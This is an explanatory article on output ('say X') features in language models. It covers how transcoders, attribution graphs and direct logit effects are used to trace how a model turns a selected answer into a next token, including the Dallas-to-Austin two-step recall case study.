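# Output features in language models: how "say X" features turn a chosen answer into a next-token prediction

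## How a language model produces a next token, and how researchers trace it

Output features are parts of a language model's internal computation whose clearest effect is on the next token. A token is the unit of text a model takes in and produces, which can be a word, part of a word or a symbol. An active output feature makes particular tokens more or less likely to come next. Researchers often name these features after the token they promote, so a feature that raises the score of "Austin" is called "say Austin". They find most of these features in a model's last layers. Output features are studied in mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain what a neural network does in terms of the computation inside it. They interest researchers in that field because they come between the processing that settles an answer and the word that appears on the screen.

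### From text to scores

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a kind of neural network that passes text through a stack of similar layers. For example, in *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic gave a small 18-layer research model the words "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of". The model put a probability of 65% on "basketball" as the next word.

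The model first splits the prompt into tokens, here roughly one per word, and looks up a fixed vector (a list of numbers) for each. This vector is the token's embedding, and it is the starting value of the residual stream at that token's position. The residual stream is a running total. Every layer computes something from the total so far and adds the result to it. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write the update at layer i as

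rᵢ = rᵢ₋₁ + aᵢ + mᵢ

where r is the residual stream at one position, a is the output of the layer's attention block and m is the output of its MLP block.

Attention is the only part of the model that moves information from one position to another. The model predicts the next token at the last position, "of", whose embedding contains no information about basketball, so anything computed at "Jordan" and "sport" must reach "of" through attention. Each layer has several attention heads. Each head computes an attention pattern, which determines how much each earlier position contributes, and applies a linear map, which determines what information the head moves from those positions.

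The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on one position at a time. Each of its thousands of neurons computes a single number, its activation, from the residual stream. The neuron then multiplies a fixed vector by that activation and adds the result to the stream (Shone and Dunlap, 2026, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*). Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, has 26 layers and 239,616 MLP neurons, according to *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026).

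After the last layer, and a rescaling step, the model multiplies the vector at "of" by the unembedding, a fixed matrix that yields one number for every token in the vocabulary. That number is the token's logit. The softmax function then converts the logits y into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(yₖ) / Σⱼ exp(yⱼ)

The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. If a component adds 1 to the logit of "basketball" and leaves the logit of "football" unchanged, the odds of "basketball" against "football" rise by a factor of e, about 2.7. Because the final vector is a sum, researchers can calculate how much any single component added to a given logit. To write more than one token, the software picks a token from the distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

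### From neurons to features

To explain why the model ranked "basketball" highest, researchers need units small enough that each has a role they can describe. Neurons are the obvious candidates, but for years most researchers thought they were poor ones. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they are active on things with no evident connection. Nick Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* revisits the most famous case, a neuron in an image model that responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons, so that each neuron helps represent many concepts.

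One way around this problem is a sparse autoencoder, a second, smaller network that researchers train on the first network's activations. It takes the activation vector at one place in the model, expresses it as a combination of a few directions from a very long list, and rebuilds the vector from them. These directions are called features, and many have a meaning that researchers can describe. The training penalises both reconstruction errors and feature activity, so almost all features are inactive on any given input. The autoencoders that *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* uses for Gemma-2-2B have 425,984 features across the 26 layers, compared with the model's 239,616 neurons. Having more features than neurons reduces the pressure to represent several concepts with one unit.

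For tracing computation, though, autoencoders are awkward. They describe the model's state at one point and leave out the step that led there. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda pointed out in 2024 that an autoencoder feature is typically a combination of a huge number of neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, so anyone who wants to know how one feature affects the next has to account for all of them. They explored a substitute, the transcoder, which takes in what an MLP takes in and predicts what that MLP puts out. In the notation of Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, a transcoder computes

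z = f(W_enc h + b_enc), then W_dec z + b_dec

Here h is the MLP's input, z is the list of feature activations (mostly zeros), f is a simple nonlinear function, and the second expression is the predicted output. Each feature has an encoder vector, which determines which patterns in the residual stream activate it, and a decoder vector, which it adds to the stream when active. The transcoders that Hanna and Ameisen use for Qwen-3, an open model family from Alibaba, have 163,840 features per layer.

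Each feature in a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) still takes its input at one layer, but it contributes to the predicted MLP output at that layer and every later one. This makes explanations shorter. With a separate transcoder for each layer, information that persists through the model appears as a chain of near-identical features. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found a path of length seven made up entirely of Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer version collapsed into features at layer 1. However, a CLT's causal structure differs from the model's own. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates in a toy model that a CLT can turn a multi-step computation into a sum of shallow ones.

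Some researchers now doubt that trained features are necessary. Arora and colleagues looked for the smallest set of units that reproduces subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, and found that about 200 neurons did so almost perfectly. Neurons had looked worse in earlier comparisons partly because those comparisons measured the MLP's output vector; measuring the activations inside the MLP gave circuits about a hundred times smaller. Cammarata argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for the classic image model, and Shone and Dunlap report that neurons in language models rarely add two unrelated concepts to the residual stream at once. Ameisen and colleagues, however, found that transcoder features beat neurons on every measure of quality they tried. But they set all weakly active neurons to zero for that comparison, and Arora and colleagues object that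 the fairer test, running the same tracing method on plain neurons, is missing. The dispute is unresolved, but it matters less for output features than for some other topics, because a single neuron can also have a describable effect on particular tokens.

### Building an attribution graph

Researchers can replace every MLP with a transcoder and run the resulting model, which Ameisen and colleagues call the replacement model, to see whether it still behaves like the original. With their largest CLT for the 18-layer model, the replacement model's most likely token matched the original's about half the time on prompts where the original was right but less than 80% confident. This is a respectable match, but it is too low to make the replacement model a good basis for explaining any particular answer.

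Researchers therefore correct the copy separately for each prompt. At every layer and position, they add an error term equal to the gap between the real MLP output and the reconstruction. They also hold the attention patterns and rescaling factors at their values from the original model's run. The resulting local replacement model gives exactly the original's logits on that prompt. Freezing these values also removes the nonlinearities between one feature and the next, so the input to any feature is a sum of contributions from earlier ones.

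An attribution graph is a map of those sums. It has four kinds of node: the embeddings of the prompt's tokens, the features active at each position, the error terms, and the logits of the likeliest next tokens. An edge from a source s to a target t has the weight

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

where a(s) is the source's activation on this prompt. The factor w(s→t) measures how well the source's decoder vector, after its passage along the residual stream and through the frozen attention heads, lines up with the target's encoder vector. When the target is a logit, the token's unembedding vector takes the encoder's place. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies the same formula to models that take images as well as text.

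As an invented example, suppose a "Michael Jordan" feature has an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 to a basketball feature. The edge between them is then 4 × 0.5 = 2. If two other sources contribute 1.5 and −0.5, the basketball feature receives a total of 3, and its activation is 3 if that total is above its threshold.

Error nodes represent computation that the features failed to capture. They have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, and a graph that relies heavily on them explains little. Because the attention patterns are frozen, the graph shows what information moved from "Jordan" to "of" but not why the model attended to "Jordan".

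A full graph is too big to look at. On the order of a hundred features are active at each token position, and even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues therefore compute how much each node influences the logits along paths of every length, and keep the smallest set of nodes that carries 80% of the influence. They then prune the edges in the same way, keeping 98% of the influence. Typically, about a tenth of the nodes and one in five hundred of the edges remain. On one acronym prompt, this left 55 nodes and gave a score of 0.70, where 1 would mean that features and tokens account for all the input to the important nodes. Raising the node cut-off to 95% kept 236 nodes and increased the score to 0.87.

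What remains still takes hours to work through, and the last stage is manual. Researchers label each feature by looking at the texts on which it is most active and the tokens it promotes, then group features with the same role into a supernode. Ameisen and colleagues tried automatic clustering but found no method that covered every grouping they needed. Some of their groups also mix features with different meanings. The supernode for Michael Jordan includes features for other celebrities and one feature that is more active on the word "synergy" than on the player's name.

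After grouping the features, the researchers found two main routes to the answer for the basketball prompt. One starts at "plays" and "sport" and runs through "say a sport" features, which raise the logits of basketball, football and other sports. The other starts at the name and runs through features for discussion of basketball, which raise the "basketball" logit and lower the "football" one.

### Testing the graph

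All of this describes the local replacement model. The original model might reach the same answer differently, so researchers test the graph by intervening on the original. They change the activations in one supernode, often to the negative of their normal values, keep the attention patterns fixed, and let the rest of the computation run. They then compare the results with the graph's predictions of which other features should weaken and which token should lose probability.

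The graph for the basketball prompt has two parallel routes, so suppressing one should weaken the answer but leave the other route mostly unchanged. The results roughly matched this prediction. Suppressing either the "sport" or the "Michael Jordan" supernode had a large effect on the "basketball" logit and a comparatively small effect on the other supernode. Suppressing the basketball-discussion features in the middle of the second route also had a large effect on the logit. Across many pairs of features, Ameisen and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.72 between the influence a graph assigned to the earlier feature and the measured effect of removing it.

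Some of this agreement follows automatically from the method. An intervention on cross-layer features covers a range of layers, and the procedure blocks knock-on effects inside that range, so changes to features there match the graph's direct effects. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, therefore treat the change in the model's actual output as the most important evidence.

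### The order of features in a graph

Their paper is the main source of findings about output features. It applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight production model, with a CLT of 30 million features. Ameisen and colleagues report that an average of 235 features were active per token in their Haiku transcoder of that size. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published cases from these successes. The cases can establish that a mechanism exists in a given context, but not how common it is. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that by December 2026 the Anthropic team had partly shifted its priorities from decomposing models completely to work with nearer-term uses in AI safety.

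For most prompts in the Haiku study, the graphs have the same broad order. Paths begin with input features, which are common in early layers and respond to particular tokens or other low-level properties of the text. They end with output features, which are common in late layers and are best understood by the tokens they promote or suppress. More abstract features, for concepts or intermediate results, usually lie between the two. In the basketball graph, an early feature for the token pair "Michael Jordan" is an input feature, the basketball-discussion features are abstract features, and "say a sport" is an output feature. Input and output features are the easiest to label. To label a feature in the middle, a researcher may need to consider the contexts in which it is active, the tokens it affects and its neighbours in the graph together.

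After pruning, the earlier tokens of a prompt often keep nodes only in the early layers, while the final token has nodes at every depth. Lindsey and colleagues infer that attention often fetches the information needed for the prediction in the early layers, and that much of the remaining computation takes place at the final token.

Paths tend to follow this order, but many skip part of it. For example, some "Michael Jordan" features have edges directly to the "basketball" logit. In arithmetic prompts, first-layer features for the "=" sign can raise the scores of simple numbers without an output feature in between.

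## What makes a feature an output feature

In the basketball graph, the "say a sport" features are active at the word "of". Nothing about "of" suggests sport, and in another text the same features might be active at "play" or "the". These positions share the kind of token that comes next. Researchers can check a label such as "say a sport" with two tests. In the logit test, they find which tokens' logits the feature raises or lowers when it is active. In the firing test, they collect texts on which the feature is active and look at what follows. A typical "say X" feature passes both tests because it raises the logit of X and is active just before X appears.

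X can be a single token or a class of related tokens. Ameisen and colleagues use an underscore for any single letter, so their "say _A" feature promotes tokens with A in second place. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) compared such units to motor neurons, the nerve cells that drive muscles, because their role is more to carry out an action than to represent something about the text. This comparison is why some papers call output features motor features.

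### When the two tests disagree

Most automated labelling considers only when a feature fires. A language model reads the texts on which the feature is most active and describes what they share. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of what this can miss. One feature was mainly active on sentences about competition in business and finance, so someone who saw only those texts would have labelled it a business feature. But the tokens it promoted were about war. The feature promotes the idea of war in social and commercial settings, as in "trade war", "bidding war" and "culture war", which explains both findings.

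To find out how common such gaps are, Gur-Arieh and colleagues wrote descriptions of thousands of features and neurons in four models, using different evidence for each description, and scored each description in two ways. For the input score, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature according to the description and five that should not. The description passed if the first five produced the higher average activation. For the output score, the researchers boosted the feature while the model continued open-ended prompts, and did the same with two random features. A second language model had to pick which of the three sets of continuations matched the description, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

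Descriptions based on activating texts did better on the input test, while those based on promoted tokens did better on the output test. For neurons in Llama-3.1 8B Instruct, 86% of the descriptions from activating texts passed the input test, compared with 71% of those from promoted tokens. For autoencoder features in Gemma-2-2B, 57% of the descriptions from promoted tokens passed the output test, compared with 49% of those from activating texts. Combining the kinds of evidence generally gave the best results on both tests. *FADE* (2025) reports a similar trade-off with other measures. Labels taken from the unembedding did worse on activation-based measures but were notably more faithful to the feature's effect on the output.

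The logit test can label even "dead" features, which the firing test cannot label because they have not been active on any text researchers have tried. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used the tokens that such features promote to write new inputs, and some of these inputs activated features in Gemma-2 that had seemed dead.

The logit test is closer to the definition of an output feature than the firing test is. The firing test helps show when the model uses the feature.

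### The direct logit effect

The logit test requires a measure of how much a feature changes a token's logit. The simplest is the direct logit effect, the change that reaches the logit through the residual stream and the unembedding without passing through any later feature. We can isolate this effect because the residual stream is a sum.

Call the final residual stream vector r. In the simplest form of the rescaling step before the unembedding, known as the final normalisation, the model divides r by a single number σ that measures the typical size of the vector's entries. Many models also subtract the average entry and multiply each entry by a learned constant, but researchers can absorb these steps into the weights. The logit of token k is then

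yₖ = (uₖ · r) / σ

where uₖ is the token's unembedding vector and the dot stands for the dot product, which is large when two vectors point the same way and negative when they point in opposite ways. A feature with activation a and decoder vector d adds a × d to r. Its share of the logit is therefore

Δₖ = a (d · uₖ) / σ

Suppose a "say basketball" feature has an activation of 4, σ is 10, and the feature's decoder vector has a dot product of 5 with the unembedding vector for "basketball", −1 with "football" and 0 with "tennis". Its direct effect is then 4 × 5 / 10 = 2 on the "basketball" logit, −0.4 on the "football" logit and 0 on the "tennis" logit.

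A CLT feature has a separate decoder vector for each layer from its own, ℓ, to the last, L. All of these vectors end up in the same residual stream, so their effects add:

Δₖ = (a / σ) Σₛ (dₛ · uₖ), with s running from ℓ to L

Using only the decoder for the feature's own layer could badly misstate the effect. Ameisen and colleagues found that some CLT features contribute mainly to one or a few layers, while others have strong outputs through the end of the model, and most fall in between. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) gives the same sum for an effect on any target, with a matrix between each decoder vector and the target to represent the linear steps between them. For the direct logit effect, the matrix is not needed because the vectors pass along the residual stream unchanged.

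A feature's direct logit effect is narrower than its edge to a logit in an attribution graph. The direct effect includes only the path through the residual stream, which stays at one token position, while the edge also includes effects that pass through attention heads. So a "Michael Jordan" feature at "Jordan" can have an edge to the "basketball" logit at "of" even though its direct logit effect on that prediction is zero.

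A direct effect also doesn't show how much the output would change without the feature. On 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues removed each feature in turn and measured how much the model's output distribution changed. A feature's influence along all paths in the graph predicted the change best. Its direct edge to the logit was second, ahead of its activation.

### From logits to probabilities

Since probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, a positive direct effect on a token does not guarantee that the token becomes more likely. If every logit rises by the same number c, the change cancels out in the softmax:

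exp(yₖ + c) / Σⱼ exp(yⱼ + c) = eᶜ exp(yₖ) / (eᶜ Σⱼ exp(yⱼ)) = pₖ

To promote a token, a feature must raise that token's logit relative to the others. Gurnee and colleagues first centre the unembedding to remove any shift shared by all the logits, so a token's score measures its distance from the average.

To see how the differences work out for the invented feature above, suppose the vocabulary contains only three tokens, each with a starting logit of 1.

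| Token | Logit before | Direct effect | Logit after | exp(logit after) | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| basketball | 1 | +2 | 3 | 20.09 | 0.33 | 0.82 |
| football | 1 | −0.4 | 0.6 | 1.82 | 0.33 | 0.07 |
| tennis | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.33 | 0.11 |

The feature doesn't change the logit of "tennis", but the probability of "tennis" falls by two thirds because "basketball" takes a larger share of the total. The feature's direct effects on "basketball" and "football" differ by 2.4, so the odds of "basketball" against "football" rise by a factor of e^2.4, or about 11. Direct effects grow in proportion to the feature's activation, so this factor grows exponentially. Doubling the activation would double the difference to 4.8 and raise the factor to about 120.

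How much the feature changes the answer depends on the tokens' starting logits. If "basketball" had started at −7 instead of 1, the same feature would have raised its probability from about 0.02% to about 0.15%. The feature would pass the logit test just as clearly, but the model would almost never output "basketball".

The calculation also holds σ at its value from the original run. But σ depends on the whole residual stream vector, so a component can change the output by changing σ alone. If σ doubled after the feature had acted, the three logits would halve to 1.5, 0.3 and 0.5, and the probabilities would become 0.60, 0.18 and 0.22. The tokens would stay in the same order, but the model would be less confident.

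Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron in the last layer of a GPT-2 model that appears to work this way. Its weights were among the largest in the model, but its direct effects varied less from token to token than those of any other neuron. When they fixed its activation at higher values, σ rose sharply and the distribution became flatter, but the ranking of the correct next token barely changed. They called it an entropy neuron, after the standard measure of how spread out a distribution is. In some cases, raising its activation made the distribution sharper instead, so its exact role is unsettled. Such a neuron is in the last layer and affects the model's output, but it promotes no particular token, so it doesn't meet the definition of an output feature.

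### The logit lens

In a technique called the logit lens, researchers apply the final normalisation and the unembedding to vectors from anywhere in the model. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) traces the idea to the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, who proposed in 2020 that the residual stream in the middle of a model holds intermediate guesses about the next token. Unembedding the stream at the word "of" after each layer gives a series of ranked word lists that show how the prediction develops.

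The same operation works on a single feature. The researcher normalises the feature's decoder vector, multiplies it by the unembedding and sorts the vocabulary by the result. The tokens at the top of the list, called the feature's top unembeds, are those it promotes most, and the tokens at the bottom are those it suppresses most. This takes one matrix multiplication and needs no text. The model normalises the whole residual stream rather than the decoder vector alone, but for a single feature this difference only rescales all the scores together, so the order of the tokens stays the same. Comparisons of the size of scores between features are less reliable.

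Ameisen and colleagues show these lists beside every feature in their interface but note that the lists are usually more meaningful in later layers. A feature in the last layer has no later layer to act through, so its direct effect is its whole effect on the next token, apart from any change in σ. A feature in an early layer adds its vector to a stream that dozens of later components take as input. It may mainly activate some of those components, and its decoder vector need not align with the tokens they eventually promote. For example, a "Texas" feature could contribute to the answer "Austin" without having "Austin" among its top unembeds.

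Early contributions also tend to shrink relative to the rest of the residual stream. In many models, the length of the residual stream vector grows exponentially from layer to layer, and Ameisen and colleagues observed this in their 18-layer model too. Since the final normalisation divides by the size of the whole vector, a contribution from an early layer makes up little of the normalised vector unless later layers amplify it.

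Researchers can include a feature's effects through later layers by measuring them experimentally. Gur-Arieh and colleagues ran 32 random passages through the model, fixed the feature at a high activation, and recorded the average change in every token's logit. These averages combine direct and indirect effects, but the method requires running the model and setting the feature to values it might not normally reach.

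### Prediction, suppression and partition neurons

Before researchers applied these methods to trained features on a large scale, Gurnee and colleagues used them to sort neurons. They studied GPT-2 models trained from five different random starting points and looked for neurons that were active on the same inputs in each. Few neurons met their standard for being "universal" in this sense; in one medium-sized model, 1,253 of 98,304 did. In the later layers, however, nearly all of these had a recognisable effect on the vocabulary.

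To find these effects, the researchers compared each neuron's output vector with the unembedding vector of every token. This gives one number per token, and the distribution of these numbers shows what kind of neuron it is. A prediction neuron raises the logits of a coherent set of tokens and leaves most others roughly unchanged. One such neuron raised the logits of numbers between 1700 and 2050, which are mostly years. A suppression neuron lowers the logits of a coherent set, such as tokens containing an opening parenthesis, and also leaves most others roughly unchanged. A partition neuron splits the vocabulary in two, and raises the logits of one group of tokens and lowers those of the other. For instance, one raised tokens that begin with a space and lowered the rest.

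Three standard statistics separate these cases. Variance measures how widely the effects spread around their average μ. Skew and kurtosis use the standard deviation s, the square root of the variance:

skew = E[(x − μ)³] / s³

kurtosis = E[(x − μ)⁴] / s⁴

where E stands for the average over all tokens and x is the effect on one token. Skew is positive when the extreme values are mostly high and negative when they are mostly low. Kurtosis is large when a few values lie very far from the rest; a normal (bell-shaped) distribution has a kurtosis of 3. The table shows what the statistics would be for idealised neurons in a vocabulary of 1,000 tokens.

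| Kind of neuron | Idealised effect | Variance | Skew | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | +1 on 10 tokens, 0 on the rest | 0.01 | +9.8 | 98 |
| Suppression | −1 on 10 tokens, 0 on the rest | 0.01 | −9.8 | 98 |
| Partition | +1 on half the tokens, −1 on the other half | 1 | 0 | 1 |

High kurtosis picks out neurons that affect a small set of tokens, and the sign of the skew separates promotion from suppression. High variance picks out partition neurons. Prediction neurons become more common from about the middle of the model, and suppression neurons outnumber them at the very end. These statistics show that a neuron singles out some group of tokens, but a researcher, or an automated test with a list of candidate groups, still has to identify the group.

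The logit test and the firing test disagree most sharply on suppression neurons. Gurnee and colleagues found that these neurons are active far more often when the next token belongs to the set they suppress. For example, a neuron that lowers the logits of years tends to be active just before a year. Anyone who labelled it from its activating texts would call it "say a year" and get the sign of its effect wrong. The researchers explain this by proposing that the neuron is active when a year is plausible but uncertain. The model also has several prediction and suppression neurons for the same kinds of token, and the researchers suggest that these neurons, each with its own errors, together give a better-calibrated estimate than any one could alone.

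Gerstner and Schütze's work suggests how a single neuron could behave like this. They compared the directions that activate a neuron with the direction it adds to the residual stream, and found many neurons where the two are closely related. Some, which they call depletion neurons, detect a direction and then reduce it. If the stream already contains a prediction that the next word is "review", a depletion neuron for that direction activates and weakens the prediction. The neuron would necessarily be most active when "review" was likely.

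In newer models such as Llama and Gemma, a gating mechanism allows a neuron's activation to be strongly negative as well as strongly positive. The same neuron can then promote a set of tokens in one text and suppress it in another, and you can't tell which from its output vector alone. Transcoder and autoencoder features usually avoid this problem because their activations are zero or positive. If such a feature's decoder vector favours "basketball" over "football", the feature promotes "basketball" relative to "football" whenever it is active.

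### Scoring features from their weights

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, extend this approach to trained features and to roles other than promoting tokens. They score autoencoder features from Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B using the weights alone. Multiplying a feature's encoder vector by the model's embedding matrix shows which input tokens tend to activate the feature. Multiplying the normalised decoder vector by the unembedding matrix gives the usual list of promoted tokens. Two further products show how the decoder vector would change what the current position attends to in the next layer, and how much attention that position receives from later ones.

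A feature counted as having a clear output meaning if it passed three thresholds: its ten most promoted tokens had similar spellings, those tokens had similar embeddings, and its effect was concentrated on a few of its top hundred tokens. One feature that passed, from layer 27 of Gemma-2-9B, promotes "freezer", "refrigeration", "ice" and "chilled". Liu and Deng applied the same three criteria to the input tokens. For attention, they called a feature a query specialist if it would direct more than 95% of some head's attention to ten other features, and a key hub if its ten strongest queries would each give it more than 25% of their attention on average. A feature can have more than one of these roles, so it may count in several columns of the table, which gives the average share of features per layer.

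| Model | Clear output tokens | Clear input tokens | Query specialists | Key hubs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 24.0% | 24.7% | 39.5% | 2.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 25.6% | 25.2% | 53.8% | 6.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.8% | 8.9% | 9.8% | 0.9% |

The percentages depend heavily on the thresholds. Liu and Deng set each threshold at the median score in one layer and used it for every layer. For output tokens, that layer was about two thirds of the way through the model. With looser thresholds, at the 25th percentile for strictness, half of the Gemma features had clear output tokens, compared with only a tenth at the 75th percentile. The pattern across layers hardly changed, so it is more trustworthy than the totals. The attention figures should be read with similar caution, because the method makes each feature compete for attention with every other feature in the dictionary, while only a few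 hundred might be active in a real text. Llama's dictionary is twice the size of Gemma-2-9B's, which may partly explain Llama's lower scores.

The pattern across layers shows a weakness of top unembeds. In Llama, almost no early features have clear output tokens, but more than half do in the last layer. Features with clear input tokens are common at the start and negligible after the first third. In the Gemma models, both shares are high at the start, lower in the middle and high again at the end, probably because Gemma uses the same matrix for its embedding and unembedding, while Llama uses separate ones. In Gemma, a feature that represents the current word "cold" can have a decoder vector close to the embedding of "cold", which the model also uses to score "cold" as the next token. The top unembeds would then include "cold" whether the feature was helping the model say the word or recording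 that it had just appeared. The firing test can distinguish these cases.

Liu and Deng then tested whether the lists match what features do in a running model. They took up to 100 features with clear output tokens from each of eight layers in Gemma-2-9B and eight in Llama, and removed each one at the point in a text where it was most active. For comparison, they removed another feature that was active at the same position and had a decoder vector of similar length but no clear output tokens. Removing a feature with clear output tokens changed the logit of its top token by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer. Removing the comparison feature changed the same token's logit by a median of at most 0.13.

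This comparison favours the features with clear tokens, since the researchers measured each pair on the token that the clear feature promotes most. Liu and Deng also used a fairer measure, the change in the whole output distribution, which they calculated as the KL divergence. This is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ. The gap was still large, with medians of about 0.02 to 0.38 for features with clear tokens and at most 0.005 for the others. In Gemma, the median effect on the top token was close to 1 in the first half of the model and reached 7.1 at layer 40 of 42, which fits the expectation that top unembeds are a better guide to late features. However, the researchers reported the size of the logit change without its direction, and they used the text that activated each feature most. The results therefore show that the lists identify tokens a feature can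 strongly affect, but not how much the feature matters in ordinary text.

Attention scores indicate whether a decoder vector may also be affecting attention. In similar removal tests, removing query specialists typically changed the predicted head's attention pattern about a hundred times as much as removing comparison features. Such a feature could be important to an answer even if its list of top unembeds is meaningless. In Gemma and in the later layers of Llama, features with clear output tokens tend to have lower attention scores than other features, although the two groups overlap substantially. In Llama's early layers the relation reverses, and features with clear input tokens can have the higher scores.

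## From choosing an answer to saying it: the capital of Texas

The best-known circuit with output features comes from Lindsey and colleagues, who gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model continued with "Austin". A person would probably first recall that Dallas is in Texas, then that the capital of Texas is Austin. Haiku writes nothing between the prompt and the answer, so if it takes the same two steps, it must take them in a single pass through its layers. It might also have memorised the ending from a very similar sentence in training. The attribution graph has evidence for both, with a two-step route and a shortcut.

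### How the graph reaches "Austin"

The two-step route has two branches that start from different words in the prompt. In one branch, features for "Dallas" activate features for Texas. In the other, features for the word "capital" activate a group of features called "say a capital", which promotes the names of capital cities. Both branches feed the "say Austin" features, which raise the logit of the token "Austin". Attention carries information from both "Dallas" and "capital" to the last word, "is".

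The Texas features provide the content of the answer, but "Houston" and "Texas" itself are as closely connected with the state as "Austin" is. The "say a capital" features provide the kind of answer wanted, which "Sacramento" and "Albany" would also match. "Austin" fits both, and the "say Austin" features promote that word. If the question had asked for the largest city in the state containing Dallas, the content would have been the same, but the kind of answer would have been different.

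"Texas" and "capital" are selecting features, which help determine the model's answer. "Say a capital" is an output feature because it promotes a class of tokens, but it also helps select the answer by ruling out "Houston". An output feature can also act on a later output feature.

### Inhibiting each branch

If this account is right, weakening one branch should change the answer in a particular way without affecting the other branch. Lindsey and colleagues tested this in Haiku itself. They chose their labels and groups before measuring any effects, so they couldn't regroup the features afterwards to fit the results. They then inhibited one group at a time by setting its features to a negative multiple of their usual activations.

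Inhibiting the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" group and the groups that depend on it, including "say Austin". It left "say a capital" largely unaffected, and the model named the capitals of other states instead.

By contrast, inhibiting "capital" weakened the "say a capital" and "say Austin" features but left "Texas" largely unchanged. Inhibiting "say a capital" directly led the model to give completions that were not capitals. The two branches can therefore fail separately, which would be surprising if the model had memorised the whole sentence.

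These interventions set features to negative values, which is stronger than removing them. A "Texas" feature at zero contributes nothing, while a negative value pushes the model away from Texas. Researchers use negative values partly because a transcoder captures only some of the model's signal, so zeroing its features can leave the rest in place. The results are good evidence of what each group affects and in which direction, but weaker evidence of how much of the answer's normal lead depends on that group.

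### Swapping Texas for California

Inhibiting the Texas features can show that the answer depends on them, but many kinds of damage to the model could make a right answer wrong. A more demanding test is to change the intermediate step and check whether the model gives the new answer predicted from that change.

To find suitable features, Lindsey and colleagues traced the same sentence with "Dallas" changed to "Oakland". The graph had the same shape, with "California" in place of "Texas" and "say Sacramento" in place of "say Austin". When they returned to the Dallas prompt, inhibited the Texas features and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

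The researchers changed only the representation of the state. The prompt still contained "Dallas", and they did not have to activate "say Sacramento" directly, but the later parts of the model produced the new state's capital. This is the strongest evidence in the case study that the second step uses the result of the first, as it would if the model looked up the capital of whatever state it had identified.

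The swap also worked for places that are not US states. Injecting features for British Columbia, China and the Byzantine Empire led the model to answer "Victoria", "Beijing" and "Constantinople", respectively. These swaps needed stronger injections than the California swap. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the features may fit less naturally into the circuit activated by the original prompt. This is plausible because the prompt asks about a state, and the active "say a capital" features may favour the capitals of US states.

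The graph also contains a shortcut, an edge from "Dallas" to "say Austin" with no "Texas" feature in between, which might reflect how often the two cities appear together in training text. Inhibiting "Dallas" can't separate the shortcut from the two-step route, because it weakens both. The swap left the "Dallas" features alone, so the shortcut still promoted "Austin", but the altered two-step route overrode it and the model answered "Sacramento". However, the researchers chose the strength of the injection, so the result doesn't show how much the shortcut contributes without intervention.

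Models don't use two-step recall on every question that seems to need it. Lindsey and colleagues review earlier studies that found it in some cases and not in others. Some of those studies traced wrong answers to the model identifying the intermediate answer so late that the remaining layers lacked the mechanisms for the second step.

### Why "say Austin" is not a bottleneck

In the graph, "Texas" and "say a capital" activate "say Austin" and also have direct edges to the "Austin" logit, so only part of their influence on the logit passes through "say Austin". Biologists and engineers call this combination of direct and indirect paths a feedforward loop.

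An invented example shows how the routes combine. Suppose "Texas" directly adds 1 to the logits of "Austin" and "Houston", and "say a capital" does the same for "Austin" and "Sacramento". Each also adds 2 to the input of "say Austin", which is active only if its total input is above 3. With both groups active, the input is 4, and "say Austin" adds another 2 to the "Austin" logit. In the table, "reversed" means a researcher has set a group's activation to the negative of its usual value.

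| Change | Input to "say Austin" | "Austin" | "Sacramento" | "Houston" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| "Say Austin" set to zero | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| "Say Austin" reversed | 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| "Texas" reversed | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| "Say a capital" reversed | 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 |

With "say Austin" set to zero, "Austin" still has the highest logit. If these were the only three tokens, its probability would fall from 91% to 58%. The feature makes the model more confident in an answer that is already the most likely from the direct effects alone. But when the researcher gives "say Austin" a negative value, the logit for "Austin" falls below those of both other tokens. An experiment that used only negative values could therefore make the feature look necessary for the answer when it isn't.

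The last two rows show the same pattern as Haiku's results. Reversing the content makes another capital the top prediction, and reversing the kind of answer makes the top prediction a place in Texas other than the capital.

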